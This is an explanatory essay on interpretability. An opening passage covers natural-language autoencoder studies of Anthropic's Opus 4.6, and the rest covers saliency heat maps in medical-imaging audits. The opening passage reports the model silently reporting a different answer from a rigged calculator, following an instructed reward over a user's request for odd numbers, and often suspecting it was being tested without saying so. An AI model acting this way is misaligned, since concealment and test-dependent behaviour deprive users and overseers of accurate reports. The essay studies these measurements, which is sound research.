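The best-supported finding concerns an early version of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained this, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model later used and hardly any others.

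The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. This strongly supports the general claim that the model had inferred a native language for the user, because the NLA's text led to a prediction about something outside the NLA. It doesn't verify every sentence in the NLA's text.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affected the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active before the tool call, had a larger estimated effect than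 one for numbers ending in 92. Attribution graphs depend on sparse autoencoders and share their uncertainties, but they don't use the verbalizer, so anything it made up can't affect them.

The NLA also suggested that Opus 4.6 often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16 percent of conversations in a test of destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction.

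The comparison with ordinary conversations and the rewritten prompts leave open whether the verbalizer was describing the model's suspicion or the text. A verbalizer that recovers enough of a benchmark question could mention a test because the question looks like one, even if the target model had never considered it. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. Changing the activations directly is a better check because it shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when someone adds it, but it doesn't show that the idea was present before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

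### How close is the parallel with heat maps?

Of these tools, NLAs are most like guided refinement and the image generators used in brain decoding. The activation constrains the description, but much of the remaining detail comes from the warm start and the verbalizer's own knowledge. A false claim can pass the round trip, just as a misplaced contour can be consistent with every coarse score. In both cases the added detail is convincing because it fits the input, such as a photograph of a cat or a passage on Korean history.

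The parallel is looser for sparse autoencoders, because their encoder receives only the activations and has no second source like the guide photograph. A feature for "Stark" in a random network correctly describes that network, much as a random image network may really respond to the only digit in a picture. The error is concluding that the network learned the feature, or trusting a label that another model wrote.

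NLAs also receive much more data than a heat map provides. Guided refinement has to produce far more values than it receives, while an NLA compresses thousands of numbers into at most a few hundred words. An NLA's false claims therefore don't have to come from a shortage of data, and better training may remove many of them.

A heat map is also meant to show what affected an output, while a description of an activation shows at most what the model represented. To test for an effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations. When they replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme about half the time. But the added direction might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when the user had asked for odd ones, because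 its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't include any number.

Such experiments test one claim at a time, and the experiment with rewards was sensitive to small details of the set-up. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including NLAs, were no better at predicting whether a prompt change would alter a model's behaviour than a method that used only the transcript.

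## What may an auditor conclude from a heat map?

An auditor checks a model for people who will rely on it, such as a hospital that wants to buy an X-ray classifier. The auditor can use heat maps in several ways, some of which need much more supporting evidence than others.

| Use of the map | What the auditor needs besides the map |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | A test of the hypothesis that doesn't rely on the map |
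| Locating the cause of a known error | A change to the highlighted part that removes the error, and a similar change elsewhere that doesn't |
| Confirming a suspected fault | The same result on many inputs that contain the suspected feature |
| Clearing a model | Tests of every serious suspicion, including features that no map highlighted |

Even an unreliable heat map can be worth using as a source of hypotheses, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of activations in this way in the Opus 4.6 audit. Clearing a model is much harder, because it requires a claim about everything the model might use on any input, and a map covers only one input and one class.

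Medical studies sometimes draw stronger conclusions. *TrustNet*, a study of stroke detection in CT scans, presents maps for six randomly chosen images. Where the model had correctly found a stroke, the maps covered the visible damage, and the study concludes that the damage drove the decision. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, the researchers advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat map focused outside the tumour. This cautious advice could also lead radiologists to trust a prediction whenever the map stays inside the tumour.

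### Can people find faults with heat maps?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built models with known faults and checked whether attribution maps revealed them. In one test, they put every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds, and its maps emphasised them. Wrong training labels were harder to detect, because the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one from a network trained with the right label (structural similarity, SSIM, of 0.73 to 0.99).

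They also had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the average ratings for a sound model and for one that had learned to rely on the background. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

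| Map shown | Sound model | Model that relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the faulty model lower than the sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, although some would still have recommended it. They rated it slightly higher than the sound one when they saw integrated gradients maps. They rejected models with other faults, such as a reset final layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong. Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can't show how much the maps helped.

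In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers turned to faults that the user doesn't know about in advance. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group and trained networks to estimate bone age. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To verify that a network relied on the tag, they used a "spurious score":

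$$\mathrm{SC} = \Pr\big[f(x_{\text{tag}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for an untagged image $x$, $x_{\text{tag}}$ is the same image with the tag, and $j$ is the class that had the tag in training. The score is the share of images whose predicted class switches to $j$ when the tag is added. The researchers counted a network as relying on the tag if it scored above 0.85. Normal networks scored below 0.1.

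The next table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag (SSIM).

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

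The absolute values are hard to interpret because even a blank map matches the ideal one everywhere outside the tag, so comparing networks is more useful. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of network got nearly the same scores, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. Clark and colleagues found much the same with watermarks. When the images had a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps of networks that relied on the blur hardly matched the ideal map (0.13 to 0.35).

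An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at untagged images. On these images, heat maps from networks that relied on the tag differed considerably from those of normal networks, except with guided backpropagation. But gradient maps also differ between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, so an auditor couldn't conclude from the difference that a tag was involved.

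The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned a random half of the participants about possible faults. The table shows the median ratings. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as images with hospital tags.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
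|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools worked for people who didn't know what to look for. The maps were still of some use, since the median for the faulty model was 3 with maps and 4 without, which is enough doubt to justify a further test.

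*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. But even if explanations from faulty and sound models differ measurably, an auditor usually has no sound copy of the model to compare against.

### Chest X-rays and the problem of plausible maps

Around 2020, many medical researchers used heat maps to show where a disease was. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods of making these maps on X-rays of patients with pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) or pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high if the map covers the diseased region and little else.

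| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average location of the disease in other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average location doesn't depend on the X-ray, yet for pneumonia it beat every attribution method except XRAI. XRAI was the best of the eight methods at locating disease, but it was among the worst at reflecting what the classifier had learned. It failed the randomization test for both diseases. Its maps from a trained network and a fully randomized one resembled each other more than its maps for unrelated X-rays did. XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image, and we would expect this result if the maps get much of their shape from those regions.

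*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6 percent lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on small findings and complex shapes. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid caused this, because software stretches 14 by 14 scores over about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell is more than 140 pixels wide.

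The classifier was nearly perfect at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. The classifier may have used something else in the X-ray, or the map may have been wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that an auditor can't tell which from bad placement alone. Good placement is ambiguous too, since an inaccurate map of a faulty model can still highlight the disease.

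In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its map looks sensible. They examined 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers, on X-rays from the hospital that had supplied the training data, from Stanford and from Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the diseases that the classifiers flagged were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors that a useful map could have revealed.

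The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then calculated how well this separated correct flags from false alarms, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the classifier's confidence scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the maps to an error detector that already used confidence never improved its score by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector for this network worse. Maps that concentrated more on the chest were slightly more common with false alarms at the training hospital, but more common with correct flags in Hanoi.

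The maps passed a randomization test for both classifiers, so they depended on what the classifiers had learned. A faithful map could also fail to reveal errors, because a classifier can base its diagnosis on the lungs and still be wrong. The result is evidence against accepting an individual prediction because its map looks plausible.

For some networks there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. If the last grid feeds into a plain average and a linear step, the class score is

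$$y^c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. The part in brackets is the class activation map before ReLU. As Chapagai and colleagues note, the map just rearranges the class score, so it can't independently confirm it.

### What clinicians make of the maps

Seven radiologists judged the heat maps in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, and five fully distrusted the model. Complaints like these help explain the demand for sharper maps.

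Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate several ways of presenting an AI diagnosis. On a scale of 1 to 5 for understandability, heat maps scored 2.73, no explanation 3.24 and a box around the disease 3.67. Half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. Participants saw each kind of explanation with only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference. The box may have been popular because it looks plausible, like a mark a radiologist would make.

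Ratings also do not reliably show what clinicians do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

### A hospital tag next to a shoulder

In a hypothetical case, an auditor suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, because one hospital in the training data had most of the pneumonia patients. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, DeGrave and colleagues showed a similar fault in real models for detecting COVID-19, which relied on side markers, annotations and image borders.

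In the coarse map, the highest-scoring cell covers both the tag and part of a shoulder. The shoulder could matter too, because its position may differ between patients who stand for the X-ray and sicker patients who lie in bed. The auditor then makes a refined map, which shows the tag in bright red with crisp edges and leaves the shoulder dark.

Joint bilateral upsampling would produce the same heat map if the classifier relied on the shoulder, so the map doesn't prove that it relied on the tag. Suppose, as in the earlier two-cell example, that the tag is white (1), the shoulder is dark (0), and a neighbouring cell with a score of 0 contains only shoulder. The tag's pixels then get 1.00 and the shoulder's get 0.12. The calculation uses the X-ray's brightness and the two coarse scores, and neither shows which part of the cell affected the classifier.

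To find out, the auditor has to change the tag and the shoulder separately. The table shows how far the pneumonia score might fall for two possible classifiers.

| Change to the X-ray | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier relies on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the whole cell | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Fill the tag with shoulder texture | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Replace the tag with another hospital's | 1.8 | 0.1 |
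| Replace the shoulder and keep the tag | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Fill an equally large patch elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The auditor can distinguish the classifiers by filling in the tag, but not by blanking the whole cell. A natural texture is a safer fill than a black rectangle. Swapping the tag for another hospital's is especially informative because it keeps a tag of the same size and brightness in the same place. If the score falls when the auditor fills in the tag but not when they swap it, the classifier responds to the presence of a tag, not to the hospital's name.

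The auditor should also add the tag to X-rays from other hospitals, as in the spurious score. A classifier that can also recognise the hospital by its scanner's noise may not need the tag, so removing the tag may change little, but adding it elsewhere could still raise the score. The average change in probability is worth recording along with the share of changed predictions, because a tag could raise the probability of pneumonia from 10 to 45 percent without changing the prediction, and the spurious score would miss that effect.

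Real evaluations use simpler versions of this test. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* blanked 48 pixels on every side of its external test images to remove any side markers. If a classifier stays accurate on such images, it doesn't need the markers, although it might still use them when they are present.

### When the outline falls on the lung

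Now suppose the classifier does rely on the tag. In another X-ray, the highest-scoring cell covers the tag and the top of a lung. The lung is dark (0) and the tag is white (1). The neighbouring cell has a score of 0 and contains bone as bright as the tag.

This is the two-cell example with light and dark swapped. The tag's pixels match the bone in the neighbouring cell, so they get 0.12, while the lung's pixels get 1.00. The refined map outlines the lung and leaves the tag dark, although only the tag affected the classifier.

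If a heat map wrongly suggests that a pneumonia classifier uses the lung, the auditor may clear the classifier by mistake. This is probably worse than a false suspicion, because a suspicious map usually leads to more tests, while a reassuring one may end the audit.

With only the coarse map, the auditor would have seen one bright cell containing both lung and tag, and couldn't have told whether the model used the tag. Even a bright cell containing only lung wouldn't rule out the tag, because the cell's receptive field may include the tag next to it. Replacing the tag in this X-ray would have lowered the score whatever the outline looked like.

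To conclude that the classifier doesn't read tags, the auditor needs to replace and add tags on many X-rays from several hospitals. The changes in score should be no larger than those from harmless edits of the same size. Even then, the result covers only tags, since a classifier that relied on background blur could pass every test.

### What should an audit report record?

The invented case suggests what a report has to include for its readers to judge a refined map.

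| Record | What it would show in the invented case |
|---|---|
| The coarse map at its own resolution, with the method, layer and class | The brightest cell covers both the tag and the shoulder |
| Every later processing step and its inputs, including the colour scale | The X-ray itself was the guide |
| The refined map with a changed guide | The outline disappears when the auditor removes the tag from the guide |
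| A randomization result, with the similarity measure and a baseline | Whether the coarse scores depend on learned weights |
| A direct change to the input, with the filling and the controls | Whether the pneumonia score depends on the tag |

To change the guide, the auditor keeps the coarse scores from the original X-ray and paints out the tag only in the copy used to guide the refinement. In the case with the shoulder, both cells then have the same guide value, so every pixel gets 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. The outline disappears even though neither the classifier nor its coarse scores have changed.

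The randomization result needs a baseline because "pass" can mean different things. Guided backpropagation did badly in the original 2018 randomization tests but passed in Arun and colleagues' study. There, a method passed if the randomized network's maps were less similar to the originals than maps for unrelated X-rays were to each other.

A method's good results elsewhere don't replace a direct test of the model under audit. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did about equally well in removal tests but produced noticeably different maps for scans without lesions. An auditor's conclusion about what the model used might have depended on which map they saw.

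An auditor who has time for only one check should change the input directly, because this tests whether the output depends on the suspected feature. It also requires the least access. An auditor can edit an X-ray and run it through a supplier's model without seeing the model's internals, whereas Grad-CAM requires the model's activations and gradients, and a randomization test requires a copy whose weights the auditor can change.

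### Refined maps as aids to reading

Refined maps can still be useful. A smooth blob often hides which part of the anatomy it covers, and a map that follows the X-ray's edges makes that part easier to identify. If a radiologist then examines it and makes their own diagnosis, it may matter little that the outline came from the X-ray rather than the model.

Even ordinary heat maps may help readers of medical images. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and reading time fell by about a quarter. They had already seen every image once before they saw the maps, so familiarity could explain much of the gain. Such evidence is scarce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies,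 found none that measured the effect on readers or their workflow.

Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with a network trained for that purpose. Two X-rays, one with the original tag and one with the replaced tag, each shown with its score, may explain a prediction more clearly than any map. Such pairs are counterfactual examples, which show how a changed input changes the output. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which counterfactual examples helped people understand a classifier better than saliency maps did.

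The stricter practice takes more work, though computing time is a small part of it. Testing 200 X-rays with four changes and three kinds of filling requires 2,400 extra runs, which a modern graphics card can finish in minutes. But someone has to mark the tags and shoulders and check that the edited X-rays look natural, which at two minutes per X-ray would take almost seven hours for a single suspicion. Deciding whether a feature is a legitimate clue also takes medical knowledge.

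Some features are hard to edit separately. An auditor can replace a tag, but changing a patient's apparent age or the scanner noise alters the whole image. To test such features, the auditor may have to compare groups of patients who differ in the suspected feature but are otherwise similar, which requires more data and gives a less certain answer.
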